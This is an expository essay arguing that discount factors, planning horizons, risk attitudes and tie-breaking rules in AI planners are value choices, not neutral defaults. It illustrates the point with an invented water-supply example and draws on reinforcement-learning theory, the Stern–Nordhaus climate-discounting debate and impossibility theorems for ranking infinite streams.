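# Discount rates, horizons and risk attitudes as unavoidable value choices in AI planners

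## What a planner must settle beyond its objective

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing a course of action in advance. Planning software routes delivery vans, schedules production lines and steers robots, and language models now write plans for anyone who asks in everyday language. In their textbook, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso describe two ingredients of planning, a model that predicts what may happen if the system takes certain actions and a search over the alternatives.

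The planner is the part of a system that takes an objective and a model of the world and returns a course of action. The objective is whatever the planner has to maximise, such as the amount of clean water that reaches a district, and the principal is the person or body the planner works for. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalises the distinction between planner and objective by defining a planner as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The reward function, which plays the part of the objective, assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Different functions can return different outputs for the same input, so two planners can pursue the same objective and still arrive at different plans.

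An objective alone does not determine a plan. The planner must also settle how much later results count, how far ahead to look, how to treat risk, and what to do when plans score equally. Principals rarely mention these things, and engineers usually supply defaults. The question is whether any default is neutral, so that a principal would need to state only an objective.

### The general form

Most planners reduce each plan to a single score and choose the plan with the highest. A plan has results at many different times, so the planner has to combine results across time. It also seldom knows what will happen, so each plan has several possible futures, and the planner has to combine these according to how likely they are. The textbook section *Decision Processes* follows this order: a sequence of rewards becomes one number, the return, and the planner ranks policies by their expected return,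 which is the average over possible futures weighted by probability. A slightly more general version reads:

score of a plan = C( r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H )

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the results in each year from year 1 to year H. C is the method that turns the possible totals and their probabilities into one number. The objective determines the r's and nothing else in the line.

The discount factor, γ, multiplies a result's weight once for each time step of delay. With yearly steps and γ = 0.9, a litre next year counts for nine-tenths of a litre now, and at γ = 1 the two count the same. The planning horizon, H, is how far ahead the planner looks when it compares plans. The risk attitude, C, determines how the planner ranks gambles. A risk-neutral planner ranks them by their expected amount, while a risk-averse planner prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected amount.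 The tie-breaking rule selects one plan when several have the same highest score. It is easy to forget because it does not appear in the formula, but *Decision Processes* defines an optimal policy as one of the policies with the best value, so there can be more than one.

Every planner has a discount factor, a risk attitude, a tie-breaking rule and a horizon, even if its author never chose them. A program that adds up yearly results without weights has a discount factor (γ) of 1. A program that averages over possible futures is risk-neutral. Code that keeps the first of several equally good plans breaks ties by list order. *Planning Horizon*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a range of horizons, from agents that look one step ahead, which it calls greedy or myopic, to agents that plan on going on forever. Every planner falls somewhere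 in that range. Ghallab and colleagues, writing about systems that plan a little, act, and plan again, call the place where planning stops an "arbitrary cutoff point".

### Three water-supply plans

Suppose a district needs clean water and the objective is the total it receives over 20 years, in thousands of litres. Three plans are available. Quick delivers 100 in year 1 and nothing afterwards. Steady delivers 10 a year for 20 years. Gamble has a one-half chance of delivering 600 in year 12 and otherwise delivers nothing. The expected totals are 100 for Quick, 200 for Steady and 300 for Gamble.

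| Discount factor (a year) | Planning horizon | Risk attitude | Plan with the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 20 years | Risk-neutral | Gamble |
| 0.9 | 20 years | Risk-neutral | Quick |
| 1 (no discounting) | 10 years | Risk-neutral | Quick and Steady tie |
| 1 (no discounting) | 20 years | Risk-averse | Steady |

Each row below the top one changes a single setting. The plans, their probabilities and the objective stay as they were, and yet every plan comes out on top, or level at the top, in some row. With a ten-year horizon the score does not even finish the job, and the tie-breaking rule decides whether the district gets all its water at once or a little each year. (The last row assumes a planner averse enough to value Gamble at less than a sure 200. A mildly risk-averse planner would still take Gamble.)

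The objective "litres over 20 years" seems to tell the planner to add up the litres from all 20 years, which rules out the discount and the short horizon. A principal who wants that plain sum should get it. But the wording doesn't specify an attitude to risk. Gamble gives the district either 600 or nothing, never the expected amount, and facts about litres don't determine whether an even chance of 600 is better than a sure 200. A principal could write the missing settings into the objective by asking for the highest expected undiscounted total over 20 years. That would still be a choice, but the principal would have made it instead of the engineer.

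The water plans are invented, but *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) describes a similar case with more combinations. An agent on a grid can move only up or to the right, towards one of six targets. Farther targets take longer to reach, and the payoffs differ in how uncertain they are. The nearest target pays 40 or 0 with equal chances, the fourth pays a guaranteed 20, and the sixth and farthest pays 40 or 30. The paper combines three attitudes to risk (neutrality and two degrees of aversion) with two ways of discounting. The first is exponential, as in the formula above, with γ = 0.8 at each step. The second is hyperbolic, under which a result loses weight fast over the first few steps of delay and slowly after that. Each of the six combinations produced a different best target.

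The same grid also shows that the settings interact. A switch from exponential to hyperbolic discounting moved the risk-neutral agent to a nearer target and both risk-averse agents to a farther one. An engineer therefore can't predict how a change of discounting will affect a plan without knowing the agent's risk attitude. Moghimi and colleagues chose the payoffs to demonstrate this interaction, so the example shows that such reversals can happen but not how often they do in practice.

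### Why the settings look technical

Some people leave these parameters at their defaults, partly because economics and reinforcement learning use the same symbol, the discount factor, for different purposes. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), economists treat it as a fact about somebody's preferences, a willingness to give up present consumption for future consumption. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards which actions to take, the discount factor keeps the sum of an endless stream of rewards finite and makes the standard calculation converge on a single answer. Practitioners therefore often treat it as something to tune.

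The thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the discount factor would ideally come from the task. With large neural networks, however, researchers generally find that a lower factor gives much more stable performance, so they lower it even when the objective contains no discounting. This is a good engineering reason, but the district gets the same result, because a planner with γ set to 0.9 for stability picks Quick just as a planner with impatient owners does.

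An outsider also can't easily recover the settings by watching what a planner does. If the district ends up with Quick, the planner may have discounted at 0.9, or looked ten years ahead and broken the tie in Quick's favour, or had a different objective, such as water in year 1. Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this: for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. They argue that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because for any reasonable explanation there is another of about the same complexity with exactly the opposite reward. They were writing about machines that try to infer human wishes from human behaviour, and they conclude that such machines need normative assumptions that observation cannot supply. Someone therefore has to state a planner's settings, or at least be able to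 read them in the code.

### Three senses of "neutral"

The question of neutral settings arose in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because researchers hoped to split a system into a value-neutral planner and a value-laden objective. Evan Hubinger (evhub on the AI Alignment Forum) argued that verifying such a system would only require checking that the objective has the right properties and that the rest really is neutral.

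People mean at least three things by "neutral" here, and a default can satisfy one meaning and fail another.

- A **value-free default** is a setting that favours no outcome over another beyond what the objective itself contains.
- An **even-handed default** is a setting under which the planner serves different objectives equally well.
- A **consensus default** is a setting that people with different values would all accept.

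Hubinger meant even-handedness, and he proposed a way to measure it. He asks that an optimisation procedure not tend to favour any subset of a given set of objectives over the others. He worried about an AI system that is better at promoting some human values than others. If it is better at promoting values that are easy to specify, those values will gradually crowd out the rest, even though nobody decided this.

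With no discounting, the full 20-year horizon and risk neutrality, the planner picks Gamble. This setting is a poor candidate for a consensus default, even though it has a fair claim to be value-free because the score is just the expected number of litres. Gamble has a 50% chance of giving the district no water from the plan in 20 years, and a good average gives residents who dread that outcome no reason to accept it. The setting may also favour some principals over others. If the planner's model predicts litres well but is bad at predicting whether residents will trust the water enough to drink it, a principal who cares about litres gets excellent plans while one who cares about trust gets bad ones, even though the parameters are identical.

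Discounting at 0.9 a year is not value-free, because it ranks Quick above Steady even when Steady delivers twice the water and the objective mentions only quantity. In a severe drought, though, every household might gladly accept it. It can also be even-handed. If water, electricity and grain would all arrive on the same schedule, the discount shrinks all three by the same proportion. Adding an objective whose benefits arrive late, such as replanting the hills above the reservoir, gives the other three an advantage. Even-handedness therefore depends on which objectives somebody chooses to include. Consensus similarly depends on who has a say, and some of the people who will drink the water in year 15 are not yet born.

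Political philosophers faced a similar difficulty over state neutrality. As *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts, John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect, and held that a state could not have all three. He thought neutrality of effect impossible because schools and other institutions inevitably tilt the social climate towards some ways of life. Proponents of state neutrality generally mention neutrality of effect in order to set it aside, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*. The parallel with planners is loose, but a value-free default resembles neutrality of procedure, in that it restricts what may enter the procedure, while an even-handed default resembles neutrality of effect. If Rawls was right, an even-handed default will be harder to achieve than a value-free one.

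Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, apply the argument to chatbots that answer political questions. They point out that declining to take a position implicitly favours the stronger side. Omitting a discount factor is similar, since it amounts to setting γ = 1. They also doubt that anyone could verify neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's intent. Intent is less of a problem for a planner with explicit parameters, since γ can be read directly. Their solution, taken from the philosopher Joseph Raz, is to treat neutrality as a matter of degree. This idea also suits planners, since a default that isn't fully even-handed may still be more even-handed than the alternatives, and this could be reason enough to prefer it.

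The most encouraging evidence for a consensus default also comes from politics. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a neutral answer by the approval it earns from opposing camps. An answer passes their test if no other answer would raise approval in one camp without lowering it in the other, and the neutral answer is the one that passes with the most equal approval. They asked 7,434 people in the United States to rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. Answers with a short paragraph for each side did best by this definition. On average, the camps' approval of them differed by less than 5%, and they lost less than 10% in approval compared with answers that took the rater's own side. People who disagree about policy can evidently agree about what makes a good answer. A planner's output is harder to balance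 between camps, because an answer can include both sides but the district has to build one of the three plans. Supporters of Steady might well approve of a fair description of the choice and still reject the setting that leads to Gamble.

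## How the discount rate changes the chosen plan

In the water example, lowering the discount factor γ from 1 to 0.9 changed the chosen plan from Gamble to Quick. Water in year t has a weight of γᵗ⁻¹. Economists call this exponential discounting, and many computer scientists call it geometric.

Quick scores 100 at any γ, because all its water comes in year 1. Gamble delivers an expected 300 eleven years later and scores 300γ¹¹. Steady scores 10 × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ¹⁹).

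| Discount factor (a year) | Quick | Steady | Gamble | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 100 | 64.1 | 50.2 | Quick |
| 0.9 | 100 | 87.8 | 94.1 | Quick |
| 0.95 | 100 | 128.3 | 170.6 | Gamble |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 300 | Gamble |

The planner's choice switches from Quick to Gamble where 300γ¹¹ equals 100, near γ = 0.905. It picks Quick at γ = 0.90 and Gamble at γ = 0.91, and few principals could say which of those two values they want. No value of γ makes a risk-neutral planner choose Steady, so residents who would like some water every year can't get it by adjusting the discount alone.

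Economists usually state a discount rate, r, where γ = 1/(1 + r). *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) gives the example of a 3% rate, at which £103 a year from now has a present value of £100. The chosen plan switches from Quick to Gamble at a rate of about 10.5% a year.

### A discount factor needs a time step

γ is easier to picture when converted into an effective horizon or a half-life. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is also the sum of all the weights over an endless future. At γ = 0.9 it is ten years, so even a version of Steady that delivered 10 a year forever would only tie with Quick. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, describe it as a horizon far beyond which the agent neglects rewards. "Far" is important here because about 35% of the total weight at γ = 0.9 still lies after the tenth year. The half-life, ln(½)/ln(γ),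 is the number of steps in which a result loses half its weight. It is 6.6 steps at γ = 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999.

The value of γ can't be interpreted without the time step, which can be any length. With γ = 0.99, the half-life is 69 seconds for a controller that acts once a second and 69 days for a scheduler that acts once a day. Suppose an engineer switches the water planner from yearly to monthly steps and leaves γ at 0.9. The yearly factor is now 0.9¹², or about 0.28, and Gamble's expected 300,000 litres count for roughly a quarter of a litre. To keep the old behaviour, the engineer would have to set γ to the twelfth root of 0.9, about 0.991.

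When γ is near 1, even a small change in it can also have a large effect. Pitis (2019) points out in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 adds over 10% to the value of a constant, endless income.

### Reasons for discounting

People discount later results for several reasons, and any of them could produce the same number.

Pure time preference gives a result less weight only because it comes later. In Scientific American's *The Ethics of Climate Change* (2008), the philosopher John Broome gives the example of a ten-year-old's death, which under what he calls pure discounting matters less if it happens a century from now than if it happens today. Broome thinks the date of a harm makes no difference to how bad it is. Some philosophers disagree, as he acknowledges, and no measurement could settle the matter.

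A more factual reason to discount is the chance that everything stops. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, note that exponential discounting suits an agent that dies with probability 1 − γ at each step and doesn't care what happens afterwards. In the district, γ = 0.9 would be right if the water scheme had a one-in-ten chance each year of closing for good, and an engineer could check that figure against the history of similar schemes. Because the chance of closure is a fact about the world, the engineer could instead put it in the planner's model and leave γ at 1, since lowering γ as well would count the same risk twice. Lattimore and Hutter call this alternative elegant but add that an explicit discount gives whoever controls the agent a direct way to adjust its short-sightedness.

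Economists also discount because they expect later people to be richer. Broome's example is the bathroom: a first one transforms a household's life and a second is merely nice. The Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician and economist Frank Ramsey, combines this effect with pure time preference:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate on goods, δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. With δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and growth of 1.3% a year, the rule gives a discount rate of 1.4%. Growth is a forecast, but η is partly a fact about psychology and partly an expression of how strongly one objects to inequality between generations. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, calls both δ and η normative parameters. For the district,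 growth justifies discounting only if water will become more plentiful. If the wells are drying up, g is negative, and the rule gives a later litre more weight than an earlier one unless δ is large enough to offset this.

In reinforcement learning, discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task has no end. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) lists this reason along with the chance of termination and the practical benefit that an agent that prefers earlier rewards will look for shorter paths, which saves time and energy. The water plans end after 20 years, so their totals are finite without discounting. If an engineer had set γ to 0.9 to keep the sum finite, the district would have been given the Quick plan because of an unnecessary discount.

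Whether γ should change with circumstances depends on the reason for discounting. If new evidence suggests the scheme is safer, a γ that reflects the chance of closure should rise, but one that reflects pure time preference should stay the same. A planner that stores only the number 0.9 doesn't record the reason.

### Is γ only a tuning parameter?

γ is more than a tuning parameter, because it can affect which plan is best as well as how easily a program learns. It doesn't affect the ranking of the best plan if that plan delivers at least as much water as every rival in every year. None of the three water plans does this, and when somebody has to give up something now for a benefit later, no plan is at least as good as its rivals in every year.

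The best opposing argument comes from Pitis, who proves that for any preferences that meet his conditions for rationality, and any γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, there is a reward function that leaves the planner's best policy unchanged. An engineer could then choose γ for convenience and correct for it in the rewards. The reward for an action would be its value, assuming the best behaviour afterwards, minus γ times the expected value of the situation that follows.

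To use this recipe, the engineer has to know the value of every action before writing down the rewards, and by then the planning problem is already solved. The rewards also depend on γ, so γ can be chosen freely only if the rewards change with it. In practice, people fix the rewards and adjust γ alone. The theorem guarantees only that the best policy stays the best. Pitis shows that the corrected rewards can rank inferior policies in the wrong order, which matters for planners that can't find the best policy and have to choose among inferior ones.

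The theorem also implies that an observer who sees the best policy can explain it with any γ below 1. This adds to the difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann described of inferring a planner's settings from outside.

An engineer can still tune γ sensibly by searching for plans with whatever factor makes the program work best, then scoring the finished plans with the factor the principal wants. If a program running at 0.9 proposes Quick, scoring the plans again at 0.99 will show that Gamble gets 269 points and Quick gets 100. This only helps if the program kept Gamble on its list of finished plans.

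### Stern against Nordhaus

Economists argued publicly about discounting after the British government published the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change in 2006. Nicholas Stern and his colleagues recommended strong and immediate cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. William Nordhaus of Yale University had long recommended modest cuts at first and sharper ones later. Stern discounted at 1.4% a year and Nordhaus at roughly 6%. According to Broome, this difference is enough to explain why their conclusions differed.

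Broome calculates the present value of a trillion dollars' worth of goods a century from now. They are worth $247 billion today at Stern's rate and $2.5 billion at Nordhaus's (a trillion dollars multiplied by e⁻¹·⁴ and e⁻⁶). Most of the costs of controlling climate change fall in the near future and most of the benefits come a century or two later, so a factor of almost 100 determines whether the benefits outweigh the costs. In the water district, the planner would choose Gamble at either rate, because both are well below 10.5%.

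Nordhaus objected above all to Stern's rate of pure time preference, 0.1% a year, which Stern justified by the possibility of human extinction. Nordhaus argued that with a rate that low, the very distant future outweighs everything else. In one of the Review's scenarios, the average loss is less than 1% of world output in 2050, 2.9% in 2100 and 13.8% in 2200, yet the Review converts this into the equivalent of losing 14.4% of consumption every year from now on. He also imagined scientists discovering a "wrinkle" in the climate system that will cost 0.01% of world output every year from 2200 onwards. By the Review's method, it would be worth spending 15% of a year's world consumption today, about $7 trillion, to remove it.

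Nordhaus called this result absurd, and many people will agree, but the discount rate may not be to blame. The example assumes that someone in 2006 knows what will happen in 2200 and every year after, and ordinary people may be reluctant to pay because they doubt the forecast. If the forecast were certain, the wrinkle would harm an unlimited number of people, and someone who believes that all generations count equally might well agree to pay.

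Nordhaus wanted discounting assumptions that fit today's markets. Broome argues that a market rate is not a neutral default, even though no economist has to pick it. Markets reveal tastes, he says, so fruit prices can show the relative value of apples and oranges, but the weight of future people's well-being is a matter for ethical judgement. He adds that people who borrow and lend often give less weight even to their own later well-being, probably because they are impatient rather than because they think old age matters less. Economists defended market rates as democratic because these rates leave the ethical judgement to the public, though people born in 2150 take no part in today's money market. Broome replies that democracy also needs deliberation, and that economists should offer the public their best arguments about the right rate.

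Another weakness in relying on the market is that, under the Ramsey rule, one observed rate is compatible with several ethical positions, so it can't be used to choose among them. If capital earns 6% a year and consumption grows by 2%, the rule fits η = 1 with δ = 4%, η = 2 with δ = 2%, and η = 3 with no pure time preference. Nordhaus used the rule to criticize Stern, whose low η and near-zero δ gave a rate far below what investors earn. That criticism is still fair when a model claims to describe the actual economy.

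Nordhaus listed several ethical alternatives to Stern's view, such as leaving each generation at least as much capital as it inherited or making the poorest generation as well off as possible. He pointed out that they lead to very different climate policies, and he didn't claim that ethics supported only his own view. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was also sceptical of the very low rate, but he argued that economists are much less sure which rate to use than they had supposed. Broome (2025), in *Philosophy protects the climate*, cites the reactions to the Review as evidence that some economists believed their discipline was independent of ethics. An engineer who keeps a software library's default discount factor is much like an economist who takes a rate from the money market, since both adopt somebody else's number without having to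 defend it.

### Which discounts let a planner keep its plans

Stern and Nordhaus disagreed about the size of the discount, but its shape also matters. Under hyperbolic discounting, a result delayed by t has a weight of 1/(1 + κt), where a larger κ means more impatience. Fedus and colleagues cite many experiments in which humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount roughly this way.

Hyperbolic discounting can make a planner abandon its own plan. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days they would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. With κ = 0.2 per day, the discounted value of the $110 is initially 15.3, compared with 14.3 for the $100. After 30 days, the $110 is valued at 91.7 and the $100 at 100.

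The same thing can happen to the district. Suppose the council wants a decision now about a scheme that will start in ten years. The table compares exponential discounting at γ = 0.9 with hyperbolic discounting at κ = 0.25 a year.

| Plan | Exponential, start now | Exponential, start in ten years | Hyperbolic, start now | Hyperbolic, start in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 100 | 34.9 | 100 | 28.6 |
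| Steady | 87.8 | 30.6 | 76.0 | 36.3 |
| Gamble | 94.1 | 32.8 | 80.0 | 48.0 |

The exponential planner ranks the plans in the same order with or without the ten-year wait, because the wait multiplies all three scores by the same number. The hyperbolic planner chooses Gamble when the start is ten years away, but switches to Quick when it is less than eighteen months away, even without new information about water. If the district has already paid for Gamble's foundations by then, it loses that money.

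The economist Robert Strotz proved in the 1950s that exponential discounting is the only time-consistent kind among discounts that depend only on the length of the delay. Lattimore and Hutter extended the result to planners whose discount function may change over time. They showed that such a planner is time-consistent if and only if its weights at any later time are its original weights multiplied by a common constant.

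One half of the proof is that multiplying all the weights by the same positive factor multiplies every plan's score by that factor, so the plans stay in the same order.

The other half of the argument uses a choice between a reward in year 5 and another in year 6, sized so that the planner is indifferent between them in year 1. A time-consistent planner must still be indifferent in year 4, or it would switch from a plan it had been content with. The ratio between the weights of years 5 and 6 therefore can't have changed. The same reasoning applies to every other pair of years, so all the weights must have changed by the same factor.

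Strotz's result follows when the weights depend only on delay. Years 5 and 6 are four and five years away when seen from year 1, but one and two years away when seen from year 4. Increasing the delay from four years to five must then reduce the weight by the same proportion as increasing it from one year to two. The same argument applies to other years, so every extra year of delay multiplies the weight by the same number, γ.

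The theorem leaves the size of γ open. Planners with γ at 0.5 and at 0.999 will both stick to their plans. Other shapes of discount are also consistent if they are tied to calendar dates. For example, a planner that counts everything until 2040 in full and nothing afterwards has no reason to change its plan. A horizon that always stays ten years ahead is not consistent, because the cutoff date keeps moving. Rounding errors in the weights matter little, since Lattimore and Hutter prove that a planner with nearly consistent weights loses little by its own original standard.

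Hyperbolic discounting is not always a mistake, however. Fedus and colleagues build on a result by the biologist Peter Sozou about hazards, events that would stop the agent from collecting its reward. If the hazard rate is known and constant at λ, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt), which is exponential discounting with γ = e^(−λ). If the agent doesn't know the rate and its beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of survival is 1/(1 + kt), which is hyperbolic. A promise that has lasted 365 days probably has a low hazard rate, so waiting one more day reduces the reward's value only slightly.

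A planner that expects a hazard of 0.25 a year, but is quite unsure of it, therefore has good reason to start with κ = 0.25. If ten years pass without an accident, the planner should revise its estimate, because the hazard is probably lower than it first thought. In the model of Schultheis and colleagues, the agent divides each original weight by the chance of having survived until now. All the weights change by the same factor, so the planner keeps its plan, by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem. After ten years κ has fallen from 0.25 to about 0.07, and Gamble beats Quick by 168 to 100 when the scheme is due to start. The reversal in the table happens only if the planner resets κ to 0.25 every year and ignores the evidence from its survival.

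### Do rationality axioms fix γ?

Time consistency restricts the shape of the discount but not its size. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the economist Tjalling Koopmans derived exponential discounting in 1960 from two main axioms, or basic conditions that any rational preferences should meet. Preferences must depend on relative delays rather than calendar dates, and they must show impatience, which means favoring earlier rewards over otherwise equal later ones. These axioms imply a single discount factor γ between 0 and 1, but they allow any value in that range. They exclude γ = 1 only because impatience is one of the axioms.

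Pitis started from seven axioms and found that they don't imply a single fixed discount factor γ. Four are the standard axioms for preferences among gambles, and the other three concern planning. First, an action the agent will never have a chance to take makes no difference. Second, if the agent prefers one continuation to another before it acts, it still does immediately afterward. Third, what happens over a long enough finite period nearly determines the value of an endless future.

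His counterexample is an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. The designer values an endless walk on the low path at 100, on the middle path at 0 and on the high path at 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up, and the designer also assigns values to some routes that include jumps. These values don't look irrational, but no fixed γ below 1 can reproduce them in a model with one state for each path. At γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the low path and the routes with jumps imply a value of −30 for the high path and −20 for the middle path, which reverses the designer's ranking of the two.

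With a fixed γ, the penalty for spending one extra step on a path also determines the value of staying there permanently. This is a problem for this designer, who regards the high path as a waste of time on the way down but a decent place to stay. These preferences are unusual but coherent, and they satisfy all seven axioms.

The seven axioms imply a more flexible form of discounting, in which each action in each situation can have its own factor. The factor can sometimes exceed 1, as long as there is discounting in the long run. Earlier theorists kept it at or below 1 by assuming that every endless sequence of events has a value within fixed bounds. Pitis thinks this assumption is too strict because it covers sequences that could never happen, such as a chess game with the same opening move repeated forever. Either way, any fixed γ below 1 also satisfies the axioms, so they give the district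 no reason to prefer 0.95 to 0.9, and hence no reason to prefer Gamble to Quick.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar result from a different starting point. The reward hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that every goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of some numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues asked what conditions a person's preferences must meet for this to hold. They started with the four standard axioms. Under these, preferences cover every pair of options, contain no cycles, and don't change when both options are mixed with the same third one, and any option ranked between two others is exactly as good as some mix of those two. They then added a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference.

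The fifth axiom is about how preferences between plans change when something else happens first. Suppose a coin decides whether the district gets Quick or Gamble, and a dry year has to come before one of them. A principal with γ = 1 doesn't mind which plan is delayed, but one with a lower γ would rather delay the plan they like less. At γ = 0.9, the principal is indifferent if the coin is weighted to land on the delayed plan about 53% of the time, whichever plan that is. The axiom requires the same odds to work for every pair of plans. In effect, putting the dry year first multiplies the strength of any preference by γ.

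Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some reward function and some discount function represent them. As in Pitis's work, the discount can differ from one step to another, though here it stays between 0 and 1. Its size depends on the principal's preferences. One might find it by asking about the odds on the coin, but two principals could give different answers and both be rational.

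This requirement also applies to a planner without a discount. Bowling and colleagues show that γ equals 1 at every step only if preferences satisfy a stronger condition called additivity, under which how strongly someone prefers one continuation to another can't depend on the length or content of what comes first. A principal who would rather have the dry year before the worse plan violates additivity, so γ = 1 is the wrong setting for that principal.

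## Planning without a discount

A planner with γ = 1 counts a litre the same whenever it arrives. This is the most natural candidate for a neutral discount factor, and philosophers and economists have defended it for more than a century. Henry Sidgwick argued that, from a universal point of view, when people live can't affect the value of their happiness. Ramsey thought it ethically indefensible to discount later enjoyments, and the economist Roy Harrod called it "a polite expression for rapacity and the conquest of reason by passion".

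Opponents of pure time discounting argue that a date alone is no reason to count a result less. Once the planner's model and objective account for closures and growing wealth, a glass of water in year 15 is as useful to the person who drinks it as one today.

In *Once Upon a Time Preference*, Traeger (2012) notes that the best-known advocates of a zero rate argued from ethics, and he tries to reach the same conclusion from rationality. His decision maker has a finite horizon and dislikes risk itself, apart from any wish for smooth consumption over time. Beyond the standard axioms, he requires that it rank gambles the same way now and later, and that it not pay to learn something early that it can't act on. With these requirements, its pure time preference must be zero.

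The water district shows how a discount conflicts with these requirements. Suppose a planner would exchange an even chance of 600 in the current year for a sure 129. At γ = 0.9, a prize of 600 in year 12 counts for only 188 in year 1, so the planner treats the gamble as a fairly small bet and wants a sure 232 in year 12 to give it up. When year 12 arrives, 129 is enough. At γ = 1 the figure is 129 in both years. (The example assumes exponential utility, with a coefficient of 0.005 per thousand litres, applied to the discounted total.)

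Traeger's argument goes further than the axioms of Koopmans, Pitis, and Bowling and colleagues, which left the size of γ open. But it depends on the planner disliking risk. A risk-neutral planner satisfies both requirements at any γ, so the argument gives it no reason to stop discounting.

### Where a plain sum works

Planning without a discount is straightforward when the period is finite and its end is known. Solms (2021), in *Comparing Discounted and Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes*, calls the total an appealing and intuitive criterion for such problems. The total suits the three water plans because it gives each one a score, so the planner can compare any two. Swapping the deliveries of two years doesn't change a plan's score, and extra water in any year raises it.

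Planning without a discount doesn't require a known end date. If the scheme has a one-in-ten chance of closing each year, a version of Steady that runs until closure has an expected total of 100 with γ still at 1.

The sum can be infinite if the chance of closure is itself uncertain. Under the beliefs that justified hyperbolic discounting with κ = 0.25, the chance of surviving for t years is 1/(1 + 0.25t). These chances shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite, so the expected total is infinite. An engineer can therefore run into the problem of endless futures even when the scheme is practically certain to close one day.

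### Why endless sums stop ranking plans

Suppose one plan gives a district 10 units of water a year forever and another gives it 20. After T years the totals are 10T and 20T, which both grow without limit. A program that records both totals as infinity will report a tie, although the second plan delivers twice as much water every year. A discount factor of γ = 0.999 would give finite scores of 10,000 and 20,000, which is why engineers so often add a discount.

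Comparing running totals gives the right answer for this pair, since the second plan is always ahead, but it doesn't work for every pair. If one plan delivers 10 in every odd year and another delivers 10 in every even year, the first is ahead by 10 after each odd year and level after each even one, so the difference never converges.

### The impossibility theorems

Economists have looked for a better rule and found strict limits. They usually write about the welfare of successive generations, but Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, points out that the same mathematics describes a perfectly patient planner, one indifferent to the reordering of any finite number of payoffs. A plan here is an infinite list of payoffs, each between 0 and 1. The theorems concern three conditions on a ranking of all such lists.

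- **Completeness and transitivity.** The ranking covers every pair of plans, with ties allowed, and contains no cycles.
- **Equal treatment.** Swapping the results of any two steps produces an equally good plan.
- **Pareto.** A plan that is at least as good at every step, and better at one or more, ranks higher.

Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that no ranking can meet all three conditions and also be continuous. Continuity here means that a strict preference survives any change that is small enough at every step. A machine's forecasts are always slightly wrong. Without continuity, even a tiny error could change the ranking of some pairs of plans, however much engineers improve the forecasts.

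*Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity* (Basu and Mitra, 2003) shows that no function that assigns each plan a real number can satisfy both equal treatment and Pareto, even if the function does not have to be continuous. A planner that must satisfy both therefore cannot use the usual design, which is to compute one number for each plan and pick the highest.

One can prove this by assigning each year a different fraction between 0 and 1, so that every fraction is used. For any number p between 0 and 1, let plan p deliver one unit in every year whose fraction is below p and nothing in other years. Adding a unit in one of the empty years must raise the score, so there is a gap between the scores of plan p and the improved plan.

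For any larger number q, plan q delivers water in all the years that plan p does, and in infinitely many others. Moving the extra unit in the improved plan p to one of those other years leaves that plan's score unchanged, and plan q is better than the rearranged plan. The gap for q therefore lies entirely above the gap for p. Every number between 0 and 1 would need a separate gap, and each gap would contain a different fraction. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such score exists.

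A planner could still compare plans in pairs without scoring them, and in 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved that a ranking with all three properties exists. His argument, as Zame summarises it, starts with the comparisons that the three properties require. One plan beats another if, after a rearrangement of finitely many results, it is at least as good at every step and better at one or more steps. This leaves many pairs unranked, but a lemma by Edward Szpilrajn guarantees that some complete ranking agrees with all the required comparisons. The lemma relies on the axiom of choice, which allows mathematicians to assume infinitely many selections without giving a rule for making them.

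Svensson's proof therefore doesn't specify the ranking for an engineer, and Zame shows that no proof could. His result assumes only a weak form of the Pareto condition, under which a plan ranks higher if it is better at every step. Nearly all of economics and classical analysis uses a weaker axiom than the full axiom of choice, and from that weaker axiom one can neither prove nor disprove that such a ranking exists. Even with the full axiom, nobody can define a ranking explicitly and prove that it meets the conditions.

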